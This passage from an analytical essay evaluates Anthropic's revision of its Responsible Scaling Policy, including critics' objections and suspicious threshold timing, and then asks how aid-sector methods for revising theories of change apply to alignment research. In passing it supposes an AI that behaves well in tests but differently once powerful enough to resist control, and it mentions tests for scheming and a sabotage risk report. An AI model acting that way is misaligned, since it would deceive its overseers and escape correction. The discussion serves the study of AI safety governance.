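| How the policy was supposed to help | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|
| Make the company treat safeguards as a requirement | Worked: it built better filters against weapons-related requests and activated stricter safeguards in May 2025 |
| Encourage other companies to do the same | Worked: OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted broadly similar policies, and some governments now require them |
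| Create agreement about the risks when a model passed a threshold | Mostly failed: it was often unclear whether a model had passed |
| Get governments to help with safeguards that no company could manage alone | Failed so far: governments had moved slowly |

The thresholds were hard to use in biology, for example. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time it ended.

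Some of the later safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. A RAND report said protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards to be easy to meet, but said this would have defeated the purpose.

Williams and Freund describe two further reasons in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organization GovAI. If Anthropic paused while its competitors carried on, less careful companies might take the lead. The pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had passed a threshold.

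The new policy keeps the existing safeguards and separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic also promised regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals on which it would grade itself. By April it had reported meeting two of the goals, which were to launch some ambitious research projects and to complete an internal report on data retention. Both goals are outputs, so meeting them shows that the company is doing what it said, but not that anyone is safer.

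Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another's commitments. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy would keep the company from going back on its commitments. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had told a skeptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". He now says he meant only that the policy stated its limits clearly, not that they would never change.

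Anthropic's policy always allowed for revision and had an escape clause. In the first version, the clause covered only an extreme emergency. The second version let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was passing a threshold without equivalent protections. Critics reply that Anthropic let people believe the pledge was firmer than that.

Not all of these critics think Anthropic should have kept the pledge. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable, and Mowshowitz would rather Anthropic admitted the change openly than broke the pledge quietly later. Williams and Freund reach a more favorable conclusion, but still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

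By the six tests, this is a fairly disciplined revision. Anthropic had the power to change the policy, kept the old versions and gave detailed reasons. Other companies could have ignored its example, so at least part of the theory could have turned out wrong. The revision is weaker on contrary evidence, because Anthropic seems not to have said in 2023 what would show that the policy wasn't working. Anthropic also graded the results itself.

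The timing is somewhat suspicious. On February 10, Anthropic judged that its newest model had not passed a threshold for automating AI research, but said this was getting harder to rule out confidently. A model that passed would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had addressed the risks of misaligned models. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the new model, so it had done some of the same work. But a team that changes a threshold when it is close to reaching it is in much the same position as a charity that changes its reading tests after a bad practice test.

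Even a disciplined revision can break a promise. Anthropic's pledge was partly a hypothesis about what would get other companies and governments to act, and the company had evidence that some of it was wrong. But the pledge was also an assurance to people deciding whether to work for Anthropic or support it, and evidence against the hypothesis doesn't cancel that assurance. The change was therefore a retreat, even if the old promise was a mistake, because Anthropic now promises less about future models.

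A company making such a pledge should put any condition about its competitors in the main text and have someone outside management approve changes. Anthropic has since moved a little in this direction. Version 3.2, in April 2026, let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers.

If the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that its models were dangerous, the company should be readier to report high risks under the new one. Outside reviewers could test this prediction by giving their own estimates of each model's risk before they see the company's.

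### How far the aid methods transfer

Aid workers developed most of the methods in the earlier sections for problems such as hunger and illiteracy. Alignment researchers have four reasons to doubt that these methods will work for them.

The most serious obstacle to revising a theory of change in alignment research is that nobody can observe the final outcome in time to change the plan. A tutoring charity that is wrong about its effect on exam results might find out after four years and can still help the next group of pupils, but a company that is wrong about whether a superintelligent AI is safe may not get a second attempt.

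Tests of the earlier links, like DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders, cannot justify more confidence in the whole theory than a group has in the last link. For example, a group might think there is a 50% chance that an AI which behaves well in every test will also behave well once it is powerful enough to resist control. The group should then be no more than 50% confident in the whole theory, even if all the earlier links hold. It can raise that limit only with evidence about the last link, for instance by training models to behave well in easy situations and checking how they behave in harder ones it can still control. Such evidence will always be indirect, so a group should say how much of its confidence depends on it.

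People also disagree about what the intermediate signs mean. Anthropic couldn't tell whether its models had passed some thresholds, and Sam Marks doubted that DeepMind's test showed much about sparse autoencoders. The reply to this objection is stronger, because researchers can check whether one sign predicts another. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a note reporting that some of its early tests for scheming had "limited predictive power" for its later, more direct ones. That finding is useful because it gives people a reason not to rely on the early tests. When two sides disagree about what a test would prove, they can agree on the test before anyone runs it, and each can write down how much the possible results would change its mind.

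Assumptions in AI also go out of date quickly. Resolution says that automated experiments became feasible because coding agents had improved rapidly since late 2025, so a research plan from summer 2025 might have been obsolete by spring 2026. An annual review would be too slow to catch such changes, but constant reviews would lead a group to abandon good ideas.

A group can avoid both problems by attaching signposts to the assumptions most likely to change. Suppose a team studies AI models by reading the reasoning they write out before they answer. Its work depends on that reasoning being readable and reflecting how the model reaches its answers, so the team should check this assumption whenever a major new model comes out. It can review its views on probability theory less often. The team should also prepare the check in advance, because by the time a year-long trial ends, few people may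 still use the model it tested.

Researchers at an early stage may not have a theory of change to revise. Someone trying to define what an agent is can't say which company will use the answer, and might invent a story about how it will be used to please a funder. Developmental evaluation suits this situation better than a diagram of outcomes. The researcher can write down the question, why it seems worth asking and what she hopes to understand in six months. If she later drops the question, she can record why.

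The funder has a theory of change even when the researcher doesn't. By paying for 60 projects, AISI is betting that at least some will produce something useful. It could predict, for instance, that within three years other researchers will be using methods from at least ten of them. If they are using methods from only two, AISI shouldn't necessarily fault the other 58, since it expected many to fail. But it should reconsider how it chooses projects and whether grants like these are the best way to spend the next £27 million.
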